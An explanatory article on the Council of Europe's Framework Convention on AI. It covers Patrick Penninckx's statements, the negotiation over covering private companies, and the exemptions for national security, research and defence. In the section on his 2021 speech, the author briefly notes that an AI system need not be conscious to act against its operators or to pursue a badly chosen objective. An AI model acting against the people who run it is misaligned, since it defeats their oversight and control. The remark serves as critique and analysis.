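# Patrick Penninckx on the scope and exemptions of the Council of Europe's AI convention

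## Penninckx, the Council of Europe and the case for a binding treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 states, adopted it on 17 May 2024. Patrick Penninckx, a career official there, ran the department that covered AI while governments negotiated the text. He also explained the project to outsiders, including students, internet-governance forums and technology companies. His explanations addressed whom the treaty binds, how far it covers private business, and which uses of AI it exempts, all of which are still disputed.

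### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though people often confuse the two. The EU has 27 member states and can pass laws that apply directly inside them, such as its AI Act. The Council of Europe includes all 27 and 19 other states, among them the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland and Ukraine, but it cannot legislate for any of them. It works mainly through treaties, and each state decides whether to join them.

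The Council of Europe's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Every member has ratified it, and people who believe that a state has violated it can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights, but they cannot bring a case there against a company. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that readers need to understand the AI treaty as a product of this organisation, because the setting affected how the treaty deals with public authorities and with private actors.

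A new treaty starts with the Committee of Ministers, the executive body, in which every member state has a seat. The ministers give a committee of government delegates a mandate to negotiate. The delegates' draft then goes to the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), a body of national parliamentarians, which must give its opinion before the ministers adopt the text but cannot amend it. Adoption alone does not bind any state. A state signs the treaty to show that it intends to join, and agrees to be bound by ratifying it, usually after its own parliament has approved. It then becomes a Party once the treaty is in force for it.

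Some of these treaties are open to countries outside Europe. The usual example is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which 68 countries on five continents had ratified by the time reframetech, a German project on technology policy, wrote about the draft AI treaty. A framework convention sets out general principles and duties and leaves much of the detail to national law or later agreements. The UN climate convention of 1992 is one example, and the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement were built on it. A framework convention is as binding as any other treaty, but its duties are broader and a state has more room to decide how to meet them.

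The AI Convention took under five years from first mandate to adoption. On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers asked an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI finished at the end of 2021, and the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. According to EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), the CAI brought together the 46 members, the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, while companies, civil society groups and academics attended as observers. In May 2023 the members' heads of state and government, meeting in Reykjavik, made finishing the treaty a priority. The CAI agreed on a draft on 14 March 2024, the ministers adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius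 on 5 September.

### An official without a vote

Penninckx spent more than three decades at the Council of Europe. According to his official Council of Europe biography, *Patrick Penninckx*, he took degrees in political science and education at Leuven and worked on the organisation's personnel policy before heading the Information Society Department. There he coordinated work on media, internet governance, data protection, cybercrime and AI. He was also responsible for the organisation's partnerships with business, so he oversaw AI standards while dealing regularly with the companies they might affect. By May 2024 he was head of the Digital Development and Governance Department.

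None of this gave him a vote, because the states make the decisions, while the permanent staff, or secretariat, organise a committee's meetings, advise it and help to draft. The CAI's chair prepared the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) "with the assistance of the Secretariat", combining wording that delegations had provisionally agreed with proposals that the chair and the staff had written themselves. Officials can therefore shape a text, sometimes a good deal, but their proposals survive only if governments accept them. Penninckx's statements about the Convention are good evidence of how the institution presented it, but much weaker evidence of what any government wanted. They also do not settle what a clause means. Lawyers work that out from the text and from the explanatory report, the official commentary published alongside it, which guides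 interpretation but does not bind.

Penninckx has since left the Council of Europe. *ESU Online Conference* (European Seniors' Union, 2024) reports that the Union, an association for older people within the centre-right European People's Party, elected him secretary general at a meeting on 15 and 16 May 2024. The ministers adopted the Convention the day after that meeting ended, and on 21 May he was still presenting it to technology companies as head of department. In *Interview with Patrick Penninckx*, from June 2025, he told the Union's president, Vercamer (2025), that he had taken the voluntary post after retiring from the Council. The exact date of his departure is unclear, but he had left by 1 February 2025, when the Council's staff chart, *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2025), listed Matthias Kloth as head of a department called Digital Governance and Sport.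 Kloth was still listed in that post on the June 2026 chart, *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2026).

### The argument of November 2021

Before the negotiations began, Penninckx gave his fullest account of why a treaty was necessary. He was speaking on 19 November 2021, less than two weeks before CAHAI's last meeting, at the Fondation René Cassin, a human rights institute in Strasbourg. Only his speaking notes survive, in French, and the speech he gave may have differed slightly from them.

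Penninckx (2021), in *Présentation des activités du Conseil de l’Europe en matière d’intelligence artificielle*, began with the harms AI can cause, listing discrimination, a "surveillance society", the weakening of human agency, distorted information, digital exclusion and interference in elections. He then described a tool Amazon had built to score job applicants' CVs from 1 to 5. It had learned from the profiles of people the company had employed over ten years, most of them men, and it marked women down for technical jobs. Amazon stopped using it in 2017. Predictive policing software can go wrong in a similar way because it learns from police records. If officers have watched some minority neighbourhoods more closely than others, the software will direct them back there, and the next round of data will be even more lopsided. Penninckx also noted that no solid scientific evidence supports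 the idea that a machine can read someone's inner state from their face.

The Dutch child benefit case fits a human rights treaty best. The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused 26,000 parents of benefit fraud, an error that Penninckx attributed to a flawed AI system. Some 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros each, and unemployment, bankruptcies and divorces followed. Here a state used a routine administrative tool and harmed people who had trouble proving that the system was wrong. The later Convention addresses at least this last problem. Its requirements, as Penninckx (2024) listed them in his May 2024 presentation, *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, include giving people affected by a system enough information to contest its decisions and an effective way to complain to the authorities.

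Some of his examples, however, involved companies, including Amazon and Facebook. He cited Facebook's targeted advertising as a possible source of indirect discrimination and warned more generally about the power of a few lightly regulated private platforms. He also pointed out that when states and firms work together on policing or border control, it becomes hard to tell who is responsible for what. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had responded to similar concerns a year earlier. In Resolution 2341 of 2020, as it later recalled, it asked for an instrument that would limit the risks of both state and private actors using AI to control people, with democratic oversight of the private actors. In his talk, Penninckx summarised the Assembly's report on the subject, including its finding that abuse by large companies was a real threat to democracy, but he did not take up the resolution's demand.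 The notes contain no hint that each Party would later choose for itself how to deal with companies.

Penninckx did not want the treaty to be about conscious machines. He called fears of autonomous, self-aware AI turning against humans "purely speculative" and partly science fiction. He cited experts who thought that imitating human cognition would take new discoveries in basic research, not just improvements to existing machine learning, and concluded that nobody should base policy on the fear of an artificial consciousness emerging in the next ten or twenty years.

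That passage conflates the question of consciousness with the question of control. A system doesn't need to be conscious to act against the wishes of the people who run it, or to do great damage while following a badly chosen objective, so setting consciousness aside doesn't settle the question of control. His description of what machine learning could not do also reflects its time, a year before the release of ChatGPT. Still, the focus on present harms had a practical advantage for a human rights treaty, because governments that disagreed about the distant future could agree that the Dutch parents had suffered an injustice.

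Instead, he wanted policy to prevent bias, discrimination, threats to privacy and to freedom of expression and conscience, and the threat to life from autonomous weapons. But the Convention excludes national defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute puts it outside the organisation's remit. His notes also did not mention the exemption for national security.

### Binding, but not too rigid

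Penninckx argued for a binding treaty even though many ethics guidelines already existed. He granted that the guidelines had been valuable in informing the debate, but objected that compliance with them rests only on goodwill. An organisation that ignores a voluntary code breaks no legal duty, and the code gives no legal claim to a person the organisation harms. He added that, according to the experts whose analyses CAHAI drew on, existing legal instruments did not suffice and AI needed rules of its own.

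The argument is sound but limited, because a treaty replaces goodwill with obligation only for the states that ratify it. The obligation reaches companies only when a state passes it on through legislation or some other measure, and much of the frustration with voluntary ethics concerned companies. Penninckx said in 2021 that protecting human rights falls first to states, and that it was up to member states to design effective ways of holding algorithms to account. Those remarks fit the state-centred treaty that followed, but they do not settle how much a state must do about a firm that is not working for it.

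He reported that CAHAI's feasibility study had concluded that the best solution might combine binding and non-binding texts. The binding one should not be "too rigid", so that it would stay relevant over time and not obstruct socially useful innovation, and sector-specific provisions could come later. The preference therefore originated with the committee, although he plainly endorsed it.

This part of the 2021 talk anticipates the finished treaty most closely. In 2024 Penninckx described the Convention as "essentially technology neutral", meaning that it sets principles for the use of AI and does not regulate particular techniques, and he gave the need to remain "future-proof" as a reason. The mix of binding and non-binding texts also survived. The Convention requires Parties to ensure that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed, and a separate, non-binding method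 called HUDERIA gives guidance on how to assess them. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, counts the flexible, principles-based approach among the treaty's strengths but expects the treaty's exemptions, including one for most private sector activity, to limit its effect. In 2021 Penninckx argued for flexibility about technology, but not about who must comply.

### The Oviedo comparison

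Penninckx cited the Oviedo Convention of 1997, the Council of Europe's treaty on human rights and biomedicine, in response to people who feared that a binding text would stifle innovation. He said research continued under the convention, which set clear limits by banning human cloning and the production of human embryos for research. He thought it very likely that the Council of Europe could propose something similar for AI.

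This is thin evidence about innovation. Penninckx said that research had continued but gave no figures, and the countries with the most to lose could stay outside the treaty. The United Kingdom, for example, licenses scientists to create embryos for research and had never signed. The treaty itself bars the creation of embryos for research, while the ban on cloning came in an additional protocol of 1998. Penninckx was recommending a similar model for AI, with a general text and later additions.

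The comparison with Oviedo does not extend to prohibitions. The Oviedo Convention and its protocol contain specific prohibitions, which states accepted when they ratified them. In 2021 Penninckx noted that "red lines" for AI were under study and the subject of an important political debate. In 2024 he described bans and moratoria on certain AI applications as a "possibility" open to the authorities. Each Party therefore decides which red lines to draw, if any. The AI convention may well leave research as free as he promised, and it exempts some research outright, but it has no counterpart to the protocol's ban on cloning.

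### From a European framework to a global one

In the 2021 notes, Penninckx asked why a *European* legal framework was necessary, and answered by citing the Council of Europe's age, its record on human rights law and its members' shared commitment to the European Convention on Human Rights. After the CAI had begun work, he said in a talk at Leuven University on 16 September 2022 that the new instrument could become a global standard like the cybercrime convention, the Council of Europe (2022) reported. Penninckx (2023) made the same comparison in *Patrick Penninckx*, a keynote on 19 June 2023 at EuroDIG, a yearly European forum on internet governance. He said the Council of Europe had developed the cybercrime treaty with the whole world in mind, and "the same goes for artificial intelligence."

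He does not say in either record that drafters would have to soften the text to bring in countries outside Europe. The cybercrime precedent may have made that problem look smaller than it was. The Budapest Convention requires governments to outlaw hacking and online fraud and to help one another gather evidence, which their police want. By joining a treaty on AI and human rights, governments would accept limits on their own use of a technology and responsibility for what their companies do with it.

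## Public authorities are bound, and each state chooses how to deal with companies

The negotiators disagreed most about how much responsibility governments would take for their companies. Article 3(1) of the Convention gives every Party two duties. A Party must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to anyone acting for them. It must also address the risks that arise when other companies develop or use AI, but it may choose how, and it must announce its choice in a formal statement called the Article 3 declaration. Four days after the ministers adopted this text, Penninckx showed technology companies a slide stating that the Convention "applies to both public and private sectors". That is defensible, but it omits that each Party chooses how to deal with most companies, and this choice determines what the treaty will mean for them.

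### How the clause came about

The first draft, of June 2022, covered AI activities by both public and private actors. Stoyanova shows that it also defined an "AI provider" and an "AI user", which could be companies, and an "AI subject", the person affected, who received specific rights. The July 2023 draft dropped all three roles and the wording on private actors.

Governments negotiated in confidence, so accounts of their positions rest on leaks and interviews, but these agree that the United States wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies. Hoxtell, whose seven interviewees included a government negotiator and a Commission representative, traces this position to American domestic law. Congress was still debating AI rules, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law, largely by instructing federal agencies. It could accept duties for companies working on an agency's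 behalf, because it already had authority over them, but not for other companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position.

The American delegation proposed an "opt-in" at a plenary session in Strasbourg around the start of June 2023. Under the wording reported in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (Euractiv, 2023), the treaty would cover AI that a state used itself or had others use on its behalf, and each Party could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply" beyond that. A state that made no declaration would have had no obligations regarding private companies. Euractiv also understood that the committee's secretariat had so far gone along with the idea to secure broad participation. The article did not name Penninckx, so it is not evidence of his own view.

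The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, opposed the proposal. It argued that AI can endanger human rights whoever uses it, and it wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out. The default mattered politically because a government opting out would have to announce that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty, while under the American opt-in it could leave them out without announcing anything.

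By the end of 2023 the committee had not settled the matter. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December offered three versions of the scope clause:

- Option A applied the treaty to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without mentioning who carried them out.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and entities acting for them, and had each Party take "appropriate steps" to realise the treaty's aims among private entities.
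- Option C had the same broad scope as A, but separate clauses on implementation required "all appropriate measures, including legislation" for the public sector and only steps to address risks "progressively" for the private one.

Full coverage of companies was therefore still an option five months after the July draft removed the explicit wording. The plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024 ended in stalemate. According to the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, and it was largely up to the United States and the EU to resolve the deadlock before the last session in March.

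The United States had no vote on the committee, but it could refuse to sign. The EU had less reason to hold out than it seemed, because the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany and France, cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious treaty that few countries outside Europe would join.

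Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly, gives the best account of the last weeks in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She recalls that the version sent out before the final plenary contained several opt-out clauses. One set strict conditions for opting out and still required states that did so to take appropriate steps regarding private actors. She preferred Option A but could have accepted that clause, because full coverage would have remained the default. Instead, the drafting group, which admitted only potential Parties, produced a new system that she calls rather "à la carte". It reached the plenary too late for meaningful discussion before the CAI agreed on the whole draft.

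The new clause took its structure from Option B and its verb, "address", from Option C. It dropped Option C's word "progressively", which makes it stricter than Option C on that point. Hoxtell credits the Commission with the requirement that every state declare what it will do.

### What Article 3(1) requires

The article covers activities at any stage in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, if they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It then separates two groups of actors. The wording is in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which went to the Parliamentary Assembly that spring.

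Under subparagraph (a), each Party "shall apply" the Convention to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) interprets "public authority" broadly, to include public bodies at every level, from supranational organisations to town councils, and private persons when they exercise official powers. Acting on an authority's behalf includes working under a contract with it or providing a public service for it. Stoyanova points out that this broadly follows the ordinary international rules on when a private body's conduct counts as the state's own, but she expects disputes over where public powers end.

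Under subparagraph (b), each Party "shall address" the risks and impacts from the AI activities of all other private actors, in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. According to the explanatory report, a Party has to adopt measures or keep suitable ones in place, not just acknowledge a risk. The measures need not include new legislation and can be administrative or even voluntary.

In its declaration, a Party tells the Council of Europe's Secretary General whether it will apply Chapters II to VI in full to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters cover general duties to protect human rights and democracy, principles such as transparency and equality, remedies, risk management and some aspects of implementation. The Party makes the declaration when it signs or when it deposits its instrument of ratification, and the Secretary General passes it on to the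 other Parties.

A Party can amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expected states that had not chosen full application to develop their approach as their regulation of business evolved, but the clause does not stop a government from moving from full application to other measures. A Party may not, however, use subparagraph (b) to cut back its existing international human rights obligations. Within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, it must report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done under both subparagraphs. The Parties will use the Conference to review how the treaty works.

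### Why "opt-in" is only partly right

Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed. Based on initial reports, the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* described the compromise as letting states "pick and choose" whether to apply the treaty's provisions to the private sector. Both descriptions are correct about Chapters II to VI, because each state can choose whether to apply those chapters to companies that are not working for it.

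A state can choose how to address the risks from companies' use of AI, but it cannot choose to do nothing. Under the American proposal of 2023, a state could have left companies out by saying nothing. Under Article 3(1)(b), a Party that does not apply the Convention in full to companies must still address the risks, declare how it intends to do so and report on the results. It cannot avoid these duties through a reservation, a statement that excludes part of a treaty for the state that makes it. Ævarsdóttir notes that the Convention permits only one reservation, which concerns federal states.

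How much this distinction matters depends on how weak an "appropriate measure" can be. The explanatory report allows a state to meet this binding duty partly through voluntary measures, which rely on the goodwill that Penninckx found insufficient in 2021.

### The same hiring software, used by three employers

A program that scores job applicants might mark women down, as Amazon's did. The explanatory report lists staff recruitment among the uses of AI that can harm human rights, so such a program is well within the treaty's scope.

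If a ministry uses the program, subparagraph (a) applies regardless of the state's declaration. The state must have measures to secure equality, to assess and reduce the risks, and to make someone accountable for the harm. If the program could significantly affect human rights, the state must also ensure that its use is documented and that rejected applicants can complain to a competent authority. Where appropriate, they should receive enough information to contest the decision.

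The result is the same if the ministry pays a recruitment agency to draw up its shortlists with the program, because the agency is acting on the ministry's behalf. But if the agency uses the program to hire its own accountant, it probably counts as a private employer.

When a bank buys the program to hire its own staff, the state's obligations depend on its declaration. If the state has declared full application, it must give the bank's applicants the same kinds of protection as the ministry's applicants. It does not have to pass a new law for each protection, because the Convention lets states "adopt or maintain" measures. An existing discrimination statute might cover equality, but if it did not cover documentation or complaints, the state would have to add measures that did.

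A state that chooses other measures must also address biased hiring software, but it does not have to follow the same list. It might rely on employment law, official guidance and an industry code. The rejected woman could then perhaps sue for discrimination but have no right to learn how the program had scored her. Under either declaration, her claim against the bank would have to be based on national law.

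Stoyanova finds the two routes hard to tell apart, and the example partly supports her view. The explanatory report allows non-binding measures across the whole Convention, so a lax government could do little under either declaration. But only full application gives the other Parties a list to check that government against.

### What Penninckx told the companies

Penninckx gave his presentation on 21 May 2024 at a Strasbourg workshop held under the Digital Partnership, the Council of Europe's arrangement for working with business. His slide on scope begins with the sentence about the public and private sectors, followed by the exemptions. None of his slides mentions the Article 3 declaration, and he doesn't explain it in his known public remarks, though he may well have done so aloud at the workshop.

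The treaty supports Penninckx's sentence in one sense, because private companies' activities are within its scope and every Party has a binding duty with regard to them. His wording was also close to the Council of Europe's own. In the explanatory report, the aim is for AI activities "in both the public and private sectors" to comply fully with the Convention.

Under Article 3(1), a Party must *apply* the Convention to public authorities and those acting for them, but must *address* risks from other private actors. The drafters had argued for two years over that difference. In a state that chooses other measures, the treaty's principles and obligations do not apply to ordinary companies, though Penninckx's slide suggests that they do. Article 16 requires the Parties to adopt measures for assessing risks, so whether a company has to assess anything depends on what its government does. Another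 of his slides instead lists an "obligation for relevant AI actors" to carry out risk and impact assessments.

On a later slide, Penninckx came closer to the legal position by contrasting the AI Act, as directly applicable EU law, with the Convention, which he described as addressing cooperation between governments on how to regulate AI. A careful listener could have inferred that the treaty would reach companies only through states. Many in the room probably knew this already. His slides list Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the partner companies with observer status in the negotiations, and Hoxtell found that business attendance at the plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. By then companies could see that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them.

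So the slide probably misled few of those present, but on its own it is a poor guide for anyone else. Three days later, the Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024) called on signatory states to apply the Convention to the private sector. This appeal would have been unnecessary if the treaty had already settled the question as the slide implied. The Council of Europe (2025) was more exact at a forum on business and human rights in October 2025, where it explained the place of the private sector by starting from states as the "primary duty-bearers". It would have been accurate to write on the slide that the Convention covers both sectors but requires states to apply its rules only in the public one.

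### The Parliamentary Assembly's objection

A month before the workshop, the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly had strongly criticised this arrangement in its formal opinion of 18 April, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally, which it said created a "significant loophole" because private entities develop and deploy many AI systems. It also thought that letting each Party decide how to handle companies made it hard for people to predict what the treaty requires. In its view, the clause contradicted the principle that states have positive obligations, meaning that they must protect people from abuses by private parties as well as refrain from abuses themselves. The vote on the opinion was 66 to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention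 on AI*.

The best reply is that subparagraph (b) forbids a Party to limit its existing human rights obligations, including its positive obligations. Whatever they have declared, the 46 member states therefore remain answerable to the European Court of Human Rights if they fail to protect people from a company. Any of them can also close the loophole for itself by choosing to apply the convention fully to companies, as the Assembly urged them all to do.

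This answers the objection fairly well for Europe, but it does not answer the complaint about predictability. It is also a much weaker answer for the United States, Canada and Japan, which the Strasbourg court cannot judge and whose objections the clause was partly written to meet.

The Assembly proposed eleven amendments to the draft, but none to this clause. Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen such a difficult compromise. She saw the duty to report as compensation for it, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would persuade the more reluctant states. That may happen, but the Conference of the Parties can only make recommendations, and a government that has publicly refused full application has already shown some tolerance for criticism.

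### Whether the negotiators lowered the protection

Stoyanova compares the published drafts and criticises the negotiators for lowering the concrete level of protection, notably by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly. They also removed individual rights. The early drafts gave people affected by AI a right of access to relevant records and a right to human review. The July 2023 draft still included a right to know that one was dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. The final text requires each Party to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are notified, and it drops the option of dealing with a human.

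Someone rejected by a private employer's software would have had firmer rights under the 2022 text than under the treaty that states adopted. But it is hard to accuse a particular state of breaking an agreement. When the committee published its revised first draft in early 2023, it presented the text as the work of the chair and the secretariat, not as the outcome of negotiations, so governments had not yet granted the protections that were later cut. The confidential record also rarely shows who asked for which cut.

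Stoyanova herself gives a stronger reply when she argues that subparagraph (b) can be read, in the light of human rights law, as a positive obligation on states to regulate private actors, including by preventing harm. On that reading, a government that did nothing about biased hiring software except give employers a leaflet would breach the Convention, even if it had chosen the option of taking other measures. The explanatory report allows voluntary measures, which weighs against this reading. The Conference of the Parties can say which reading it accepts when it considers the first national reports.

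## What the treaty leaves out: national security, research and defence

A Party's declaration determines how it deals with companies, but some uses of AI fall outside the Convention regardless of who carries them out. Article 3 contains exclusions for national security, research and development, and national defence. The CAI had agreed on all three by March 2024, and the wording barely changed before adoption.

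Patrick Penninckx's May 2024 slide on the treaty's scope addressed national security, research and defence in two lines. The first listed "limited exemptions" for national security and for research and development. The second attributed the exclusion of defence to the Statute, the Council of Europe's founding treaty of 1949. On this account, the drafters chose to make the first two exemptions but had no power to include defence. No later remarks by him on any of the three have been found.

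### National security

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may still choose to hold its intelligence services to the treaty's standards. The exemption is subject to "the understanding" that the activities are consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes.

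An "understanding" is weaker than the "shall" that the drafters used for duties elsewhere in the article, but in the explanatory report the Council of Europe writes that these activities "must" comply with the state's international obligations. If they interfere with human rights, they need a basis in law and must respect the essence of the right. Where the relevant treaty requires it, they must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The proviso mostly restates duties that states already have under other treaties.

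According to the explanatory report, the exemption applies only in so far as an activity relates to national security. The Convention still covers a dual-use system when it is used for other purposes. It also covers ordinary police work, even against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. But the exemption applies to every type of entity, so it covers a contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself.

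These boundaries depend on the term "national security", which neither the treaty nor the report defines. EU law shows how hard it is to define. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou discusses a 2020 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice tried to separate national from public security. On her reading, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. Terrorism can be either kind of threat, and she finds the line difficult to apply because the two concepts protect much the same interests and security agencies increasingly work with the police.

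A Party also does not have to tell anyone when it uses the exemption. The Article 3 declaration concerns only companies, and the reporting duty in Article 24 refers only to Article 3(1). Article 26 requires national bodies to oversee compliance with the Convention's obligations, but these bodies have no obligations to oversee where a state does not apply the Convention. A government could classify a border surveillance programme as national security without having to inform the other Parties.

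Early in 2024, before the final plenary, some fifty organisations urged the negotiators to "unequivocally reject blanket exemptions" for national security and defence. They included Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and several of the official observers at the talks. In ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, they argued that nothing justified the "unconditional waiving" of the safeguards that usually apply in these fields. The proviso makes the final exemption for national security conditional, but it is still a blanket exemption in the sense that a government may set aside the whole Convention, including articles it could follow without revealing any secrets, and does not have to show that this is necessary.

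In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, contrast the AI treaty with the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the older treaty, a government may cite national security to justify restricting privacy or free expression, and the Strasbourg court then examines whether the restriction was lawful, necessary and proportionate. Under the AI treaty, the activity is exempt from the start, so the government does not have to justify it. Babická and Giacomin misquote the AI treaty's exemption, writing "national interests" for "national security interests", which makes it look far wider than it is. Their contrast still holds for the real wording, though they admit that the court has sometimes allowed governments a good deal of latitude.

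The exemption can fairly be called "limited" in the activities it covers, at least if governments interpret national security honestly. But once an activity qualifies, a government can set aside much of the treaty.

### Research and development

The research exclusion is automatic, because under Article 3(3) the Convention "shall not apply" to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two provisions apply in any case. Article 13 calls on Parties to enable supervised environments for developing and testing AI, and Article 25(2) has them exchange information about risks, including those that arise in research.

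The exception for testing removes most of what the exclusion might otherwise have covered. Article 3(1) already limits the Convention to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a harmless test would fall outside the treaty even without the exclusion in Article 3(3). A test that could cause such interference is covered despite the exclusion. The exclusion matters more for earlier work, such as designing a system, collecting data and training a model. Some of that work might count as "similar activities", but the explanatory report does not explain the phrase.

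Babická and Giacomin object that without any check at this stage, developers may build systems that violate human rights by design. They also note that the original draft explicitly covered design and development. The explanatory report partly answers their objection by saying that systems, once available for use, must in principle comply with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development". A government that applies the Convention in full could not excuse a biased hiring program on the ground that the bias arose during research. But by the time anyone raises the issue, the program may already have rejected many applicants.

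It is also unclear when a system becomes available. A developer might use a powerful model inside the company for months before selling it. If internal use counts as making the model available, the exclusion ends when that use begins. Otherwise, the model stays outside the treaty until it is supplied to others, unless the company tests it in a way that could endanger rights. The explanatory report lists "supply/making the systems available for use" as one stage in a system's life, which slightly favours the view that only supply to others counts. That would leave a gap for systems that can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to them. For ordinary trials of new products, though, Penninckx's word "limited" is accurate.

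### Defence and the Statute

Article 3(4) places "matters relating to national defence" outside the Convention without qualification. The drafters took this wording from Article 1(d) of the Statute, which excludes the same matters from the Council of Europe's own scope. Penninckx's slide therefore gives the official reason for the exclusion. If that reason is sufficient, the critics who wanted the treaty to cover defence were asking the CAI to exceed the organisation's powers.

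The wording comes from the Statute, but it is less clear that the Statute required so complete an exclusion. Babická and Giacomin accept that weaponry, alliances, military spending and the conduct of operations lie outside the Council of Europe's competence. But the Statute also gives the Council competence over human rights, and the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for defence. Its Article 15 lets states suspend some of their obligations in time of war, which would be pointless if those obligations did not apply in wartime. On this argument, the drafters could have excluded weapons and strategy and still protected people whose rights a military system affects.

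Babická and Giacomin report that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion for systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, to bring the treaty into line with the AI Act. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that defence was purely a question of the Council of Europe's powers, although the Commission may only have wanted certainty, since the Statute binds the Council's members and not the EU. *The AI Convention*, from the trade publication SecurityWeek, described the exclusions together as the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". Penninckx's separate explanation for defence is more accurate, because the limit in the Statute is real and long predates the negotiations, though it also suited governments that did not want to discuss their armed forces.

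The defence exclusion covers a growing use of AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes militaries as rapidly bringing AI into life-and-death decisions, including which targets to choose, what kind of force to use and how much weight to give likely civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch prepared the briefing for informal UN exchanges in June 2026, where states discussed the subject with outside groups. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) contains recommendations for the same meeting. In 2021, Penninckx had named autonomous weapons as a threat to life that policy should prevent, but the treaty that followed does not cover their military use.

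Despite the Statute, part of the Council of Europe has addressed military AI. In *AI in conflict* (2026), the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights imagined algorithmic profiling that turns the selection of military targets into an automated "factory of targets", and argued that the time had come to disarm AI. A commissioner's public appeal has much less force than a treaty, but it suggests that the human rights side of military AI is within the organisation's remit.

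### One face recognition system in four settings

Suppose a company sells software that compares faces on camera with a watchlist. If the police use it at a railway station to look for wanted robbers, the Convention applies, because the police are a public authority and this is ordinary law enforcement. The state must have measures for assessing risks such as false matches, and anyone officers stop because of a false match must have an effective way to complain. If the police add terrorism suspects to the watchlist, the government could argue that this part of the work is exempt because it protects national security, but the search for robbers would remain within the treaty.

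An intelligence service might use the same software to follow a suspected foreign agent. The government may then rely on Article 3(2) and not apply the Convention. In a Council of Europe member state, the suspect would still have a right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights, so the surveillance would need to be proportionate and have a legal basis. But the AI treaty would not require the state to document the system or provide a way to complain about it. Documentation and independent oversight are particularly useful to people under secret surveillance, because they may never learn that they have grounds to complain.

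If an army uses the software to identify enemy fighters at a checkpoint in a war zone, Article 3(4) excludes the activity altogether. The government could adopt similar safeguards in its own law, but the Convention would not require them. The law of armed conflict and the state's human rights obligations would still apply. The exclusion is less certain to apply if soldiers use the software to help the police at a demonstration at home, because the Convention does not define national defence and crowd control is not obviously part of it.

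Finally, the company might test an unreleased version on a shopping street. Article 3(3) normally excludes research on systems that are not yet available, but the Convention covers this trial because the cameras record passers-by who have not agreed to take part, which could interfere with their privacy. A laboratory test with volunteers would probably remain excluded. If the police run the street trial, the state must apply the Convention to it. If the company runs it for itself, the state's duties depend on its Article 3 declaration. If an intelligence service runs it, the government may still be able to use the national security exemption.

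### Whether other human rights treaties fill the gap

Defenders of the exclusions can reply that the excluded activities remain subject to other treaties. The Council of Europe makes this point in the explanatory report about both national security and defence. It lists the European and American conventions on human rights and the two main UN covenants among the treaties that still apply to national security. It adds that the AI treaty is not intended to create new human rights, so a person watched by an intelligence service does not lose a right because of the exemption. Vogiatzoglou, who had signed the open letter, finds the exemption hard to justify but agrees that EU governments remain liable under these treaties if their AI systems violate human rights.

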